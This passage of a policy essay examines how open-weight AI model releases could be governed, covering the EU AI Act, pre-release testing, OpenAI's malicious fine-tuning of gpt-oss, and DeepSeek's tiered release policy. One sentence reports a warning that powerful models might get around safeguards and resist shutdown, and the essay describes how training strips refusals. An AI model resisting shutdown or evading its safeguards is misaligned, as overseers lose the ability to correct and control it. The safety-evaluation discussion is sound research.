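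A claim that the developer was merely careless would depend partly on whether a court saw the model as a book or a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide and had sued its publisher. The court held that product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book, but suggested that the law might cover software that fails to work as designed. Weights look more like software than a book, but a model that helps a criminal may be working as designed. The victim would also have to show that the release made a difference, which would be hard if the attacker could have used another model.

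### What the European Union can order

The EU's AI Act regulates developers that offer general-purpose models on the European market. It exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model. The developer must still follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

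The European Commission's guidelines do not count a licence as open source if it requires some users to buy separate commercial rights or restricts users above a certain size, even if the model is free to download. Kimi K3's licence would probably fail this test because of its terms for large companies that sell access.

The exemption also ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American limit from 2025. A model with K3's 104 billion active weights reaches that threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably above it. Its developer would have to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not require a licence before release,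 but developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

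These powers suit hosted models, which a company can switch off for European customers. The Act defines recall for AI systems, the finished products people use, as an attempt to have them returned, taken out of service or disabled, but does not define it separately for models. With open weights, the Commission could make the developer close its download page, stop offering the model through its own service and perhaps warn known users. Existing copies would still work, so a recall could do little more than end official distribution.

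Companies that build the model into their own products would be easier to reach, because national regulators can act against unsafe AI systems. The Act imposes no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. It gives the Commission some power over publication and national authorities some power over business use, but it does not make private possession of a withdrawn model illegal. A member state would need another law to ban possession, though ordinary criminal law would still apply to an attack that used the model.

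European courts accept prior restraints more readily than American ones, but they too consider whether the information is already public. In the 1980s the British government obtained court orders to stop newspapers reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former intelligence officer. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1991 that the orders were justified at first, but not after the book was published in the United States and its contents were no longer secret. A government defending a ban on widely copied weights could reply that it was trying to limit their use, not keep them secret. That argument might work better for restricting businesses than for forbidding newspapers to describe how the model works.

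The EU has also made it easier to sue for harm done by software. Under a new directive, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data if they show that a product was defective and caused the harm. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist but perhaps not a company that uses free weights to attract customers. It applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it doesn't cover K3 or GLM-5.2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can normally sue the importer, but there may be no importer when people download a model directly from a Chinese company.

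## Deciding before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can still test or change the model, delay its release, or keep it on its own servers. At that stage, a government that wants to influence the release has to deal with only one company. But both have to decide before outsiders have used the weights, so they depend heavily on tests meant to predict what people will do with them.

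### Ways to control a release in advance

Developers of open models have often reported how frequently their models refuse harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this covers only the published version, which a determined attacker will change. Testers learn more if they first remove the refusals and then measure what the model can do. They can also add the training and tools that a skilled attacker might use.

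If testers find a dangerous ability, the developer may be able to weaken it before release. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced cyberattack abilities. Weakening an ability helps less if users can easily train it back in.

A developer can also release a model in stages. Before publishing the weights, it can host the model for a few months and watch how people misuse it. This will reveal some problems, though patient attackers may wait for the weights.

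Delaying release is most useful when defenders have a specific task to finish first. If a model is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, its developer could give software makers access before publishing the weights, so they can find and repair the worst flaws. In biology, the wait could last years. A fixed six-month wait would be easier to enforce than one that lasts until defenders finish, but it might be far too long for one model and too short for another.

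Many developers have set thresholds, abilities that trigger extra precautions when a model approaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the companies' policies commonly cover help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The companies promise to protect the weights against more skilled thieves as a model's abilities become more worrying. These promises imply a limit on open release even where a policy doesn't mention one, because publishing the weights would give them to the same thieves.

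Under a licensing system, a government agency would decide whether a model could be released, just as regulators in most countries must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. The agency would need skilled testers and a rule about which models need a licence. A rule based on the amount of computing used in training would be fairly easy to check, but it could miss a smaller model that had learned dangerous abilities from a larger one through distillation. A rule based on abilities would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to test a model to find out whether it needed a licence.

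### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out one of the most detailed tests of this kind before it published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, a process they called malicious fine-tuning.

They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. The attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. They used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

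The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities with some adjustment of the training settings. Because training could remove the refusals, a test that relied on them would have been misleading. On one set of questions about planning a biological attack, for example, the published version scored zero because it refused to answer.

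For biology, the team also trained the model to search the web. The training material included public and internal biology questions, as well as laboratory instructions with mistakes that another OpenAI model had inserted for gpt-oss to find. The team added the instructions because gpt-oss trailed human experts most at spotting such mistakes.

The researchers then compared the altered model with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 with its refusals removed, and with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table gives the results of their four main biology tests.

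| Test | What the model had to do | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon | Worse | No clear difference |
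| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

The altered model beat the human experts on the long written answers but not at finding errors in laboratory instructions. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. So the claim in the paper's summary that gpt-oss underperformed o3 fits OpenAI's own tests better than the outside ones.

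The team did not give the Chinese models the same malicious training. An attacker could have improved those too, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. However, the researchers may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because they had fairly little training data and used simple tools.

OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training. To test the effect, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The two did about equally well on biology, so halving the data apparently made little difference. O'Brien and colleagues, who had removed nearly all the relevant text, saw a large effect.

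Malicious training improved cyber skills much less. The team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a program or decode a file to find hidden text. On harder challenges that it had not trained on, the model improved slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. It never matched o3. The team also tested models on five simulated networks, where a model has to link many steps into one attack. Without hints, every model failed all five.

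The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The model failed mostly through ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching through downloaded code could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

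OpenAI concluded that even the altered model stayed below the level it calls High, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create a known biological threat. It also found that the release would add at most slightly to the biological abilities of open models, and it published the weights.

The cyber results no longer describe current open models. Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 got well into one of AISI's simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues had expected something like this, and warned that even small open models might eventually reach High. They also cautioned against judging every release only by its marginal risk.

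### When the developer judges its own release

OpenAI chose the imaginary attacker, the tests, the comparison models and the danger level, and then decided whether the results were good enough. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached High. The finding that gpt-oss is mostly weaker than o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to rate o3 below High. A month earlier, OpenAI had decided to treat another hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so its best models were already close to that level.

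OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release the model. Chinese companies were taking over the market for open models, and developers who build on a company's free model may later pay for its hosted ones. This doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong, but if the results had been borderline, outsiders could not have told whether commercial pressure had tipped the decision.

But nobody outside OpenAI could have done all of this work, because the team had the unpublished weights and some of the best training software. A weaker outside team might have missed abilities that OpenAI's team found. OpenAI also involved SecureBio and took comments from METR and others. The paper states its limits, and anyone can now download gpt-oss and repeat much of the work. If someone found a mistake, though, it would be too late to withhold the weights.

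One remedy is to give independent testers the model before release, along with the developer's training tools and enough time to use them. Their findings would have more influence if the developer could not stop them from publishing a summary, or if a government could block the release because of what they found. But such tests are expensive. A company like OpenAI can easily afford to imitate an attacker with a million dollars to spend, but a university group or small company may not be able to. A government that required such tests would probably have to exempt weaker models or share the cost.

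### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek once wrote, in a description of how it trains its models, that it publicly released all its model weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* complained that the documents released with DeepSeek's V3.2 model did not mention any pre-release safety tests. Transformer did not think V3.2 was likely to be dangerous, but argued that a developer has to start testing before it builds a dangerous model.

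On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a new policy that sets conditions for releasing weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek assigns each model one of three levels in each area. The table follows the accounts in 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

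| Level | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The normal safety assessment |
| L2 | As strong as the best open-weight model or stronger, but weaker than the world's leading models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails and approval from an internal committee; DeepSeek must also consider releasing in stages |
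| L3 | As strong as the leading models or stronger | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin and records it internally; otherwise no open release |

A red line is the level of risk DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the gap between that level and the risk that remains after precautions. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

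DeepSeek's policy treats publishing a model's weights and hosting the model as separate decisions. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that the company may approve a model for its website and still keep the weights private. It plans to test models intended for download with its online service's filters switched off. This is sensible, but if testers stop there, the test is weaker than OpenAI's, because users can also train away the model's refusals and teach it new skills.

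DeepSeek has not withheld any model under the policy and says it remains committed to open weights. The strictest level, L3, may rarely apply because DeepSeek trails the leading American companies. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models overall. A model can trail in general ability and still match the leaders in one dangerous area, but for now the conditions at L2 probably matter more.

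The levels also move as other companies improve their models. Suppose, using invented scores, that a model can do serious damage in cyberattacks once it scores 80. This year the best open model scores 60 and the best hosted one 75. DeepSeek's new model scores 65, so it falls in L2 and needs a red-line analysis. A year later, another company has published a model that scores 85, and DeepSeek's next model scores 82. That model falls in L1 and faces the lightest conditions, even though it can do serious damage.

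DeepSeek could reply that withholding the second model would achieve little, because attackers already have a better one. That is often true, but it means the least cautious publisher determines what the policy allows. DeepSeek requires its staff to estimate both how much a model adds to existing risk and how much it contributes to the total over time. This might help if they act on the second estimate.

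Outsiders will find it hard to check the most important judgements. The red lines in DeepSeek's policy rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is only beginning, according to the policy text quoted by Actualno. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a committee of at least seven people from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams must approve releases at L2 and above, and can invite outside experts. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

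DeepSeek promises to publish, with each model, its reasons for releasing the model and a summary of its test results, including any from outside tests. It also paid Concordia AI to assess a version of V4 Pro, and Concordia published the assessment in November. This is a large change for a Chinese developer. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only about 31 (3.6%) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to Actualno.

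The policy could help or hurt DeepSeek commercially. The Russian business magazine Inc. points out that if DeepSeek keeps its best models private, corporate customers may depend more on its cloud service. But many of those customers chose DeepSeek because they could run its models themselves, and they could move to Alibaba or Moonshot.

### What governments have decided

In a 2024 report, the US agency NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but it did not rule out restrictions on later models. It judged the evidence too thin to justify either restrictions or a promise never to impose them. It recommended that officials collect evidence about risks, decide which findings would call for action, and keep enough expertise to act on them.

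NTIA's monitoring approach was a reasonable response to the models of 2024, since a ban would have given up real benefits to prevent harms that nobody had demonstrated. Monitoring works well if danger grows gradually and gives some warning, as when criminals use each new model for slightly better scams. It is less useful if the first clear evidence is a disaster, because the weights will already be public. The approach therefore depends on testing models before release, or at least on testing hosted models to learn what open ones will be able to do some months later.

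The Trump administration has been more favourable to open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish them, partly so that other countries would build on American technology instead of Chinese. The White House's voluntary review of advanced models in August 2026 reportedly left out open-weight models. MacCarthy blames the omission on lobbying led by Nvidia.

Exempting open models from review before release is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company can fix a problem found in a hosted model after launch, but it can't fix copies of an open model that others have downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open models. If supporters of the exemption object that even a voluntary review could become an expected step that small developers cannot afford, the government could review only the most capable models. The EU already requires developers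 of the most capable models to assess serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights.

The Chinese government has encouraged open release while becoming more worried about it. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged people to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that he warned about AI's advance in the same speech, and suggests that limits on openness may now be necessary.

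Until recently, Chinese rules mainly covered online services for the public inside China, according to Actualno. Companies that put weights on international websites treated the weights as research tools and a way to catch up with American rivals. In September a Chinese standards committee warned for the first time that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist being switched off. Actualno attributes DeepSeek's policy directly to this change in attitude. DeepSeek's choice of risks fits that explanation, but the company may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers and regulators.

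### Rival proposals and who would gain

Anthropic wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or hosted. This would close the gap in the White House's review, and Anthropic's own models would have to pass too. But Anthropic sells only hosted models, and cheap open ones compete with them, so the design of the tests could be worth a lot of money to the company.

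Giving open and hosted models the same test would not necessarily be fair. If testers left the normal safeguards on for both, the open model would look safer than it is, because users can remove those safeguards. If they switched off the safeguards on both, a hosted model might fail because of abilities that its host can partly control. It would be fairer to test each model in the form attackers could realistically get, and to check how well the host protects its weights from theft. Open models would probably fail such a test more often, but for safety reasons rather than because of who made them.

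"Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a July 2026 letter, argues that openness makes AI safer, but the companies behind it also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run their own models, and Microsoft rents them servers. This does not make the argument wrong, and the Hugging Face case gives it some support. But if outsiders discovered a dangerous ability only after release, attackers would already have the model.

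The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, has proposed a legal safe harbour. A safe harbour protects a company from certain lawsuits or penalties if it takes specified precautions. A developer that had tested its model with safeguards removed and published the results might, for example, be protected from a negligence claim. This would reward careful developers without making anyone ask permission, and it would give small companies some certainty about what the law requires. But it would do little to influence a developer that does not fear American courts, and if the required tests were too easy, it could protect a negligent company.

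*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiered release, in which a developer opens a model only as far as its safety tests justify. The developer could release a weak model to the public but give only researchers supervised access to a stronger one. DeepSeek's policy has adopted a version of this approach. It is hard to decide who should set the tiers. If each company sets its own, a cautious one may lose customers to a rival that puts an equally capable model in a less restricted tier.

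Neither think tank sells AI models, so they have less direct commercial interest than the companies do. The proposals are also easier to combine than they seem in the public debate. A government could leave weaker models alone, require tests for the strongest and offer legal protection to developers that pass. It would still have to decide what to do when a model fails the tests, and the signatories of the July letter would probably oppose letting officials block publication.

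### When another country publishes anyway

All of these proposals have the same weakness, because a government can make rules only for developers within its reach. If Washington forbids an American company to publish a dangerous model and a Chinese company publishes an equally good one a month later, the rule has only delayed the public release of such a model by a month.

To see when restraint is worth more, suppose three companies in different countries will be able to publish a model with the same dangerous ability: A now, B in six months and C in 14 months.

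| Who withholds the weights | When attackers get the ability | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Now | None |
| A only | Month 6 | 6 months |
| B only | Now | None |
| A and B | Month 14 | 14 months |

Company B achieves nothing by holding back alone, but adds eight months if A also holds back. A rule in A's country is useful on its own only while A is ahead of everyone else who would publish. The leader therefore has a better reason to hold back first, and the followers have a better reason to join once it has.

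American companies currently have the strongest models and mostly do not publish their weights. If the best open models trail by four to eight months, an American law against publishing the most dangerous weights would preserve a delay of about that length before equally capable open models appear. The law would change little while the companies keep those weights private anyway, but it would stop any of them from later deciding to publish. It would also do little harm, because it would not cover the weaker models that American companies do publish.

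A Chinese rule would have more immediate effects, since Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. The Chinese government can also put pressure on all of them at once, while DeepSeek's policy binds only DeepSeek. But China would be giving up open releases, which have brought its companies hundreds of millions of downloads, and it would want some assurance that American companies would not release open models in their place.

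Each side's carelessness also gives the other an excuse. Transformer argued that DeepSeek's apparent failure to test V3.2 strengthened the case for American companies to cut corners, because a company can say it has no reason to hold back if dangerous models will exist regardless. It also strengthened the case for limiting China's access to chips. DeepSeek's new policy weakens both arguments a little, and would weaken them more if outsiders could see the safety margins.

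An agreement between the two governments not to publish certain weights would be easier to check than most arms agreements, because anyone can see when a model appears on a public website. Someone could still anonymously upload a stolen or secretly released copy, and the governments might argue about where it came from. A single company could also defeat the agreement by publishing, as Joliot defeated the physicists' pact in 1939.
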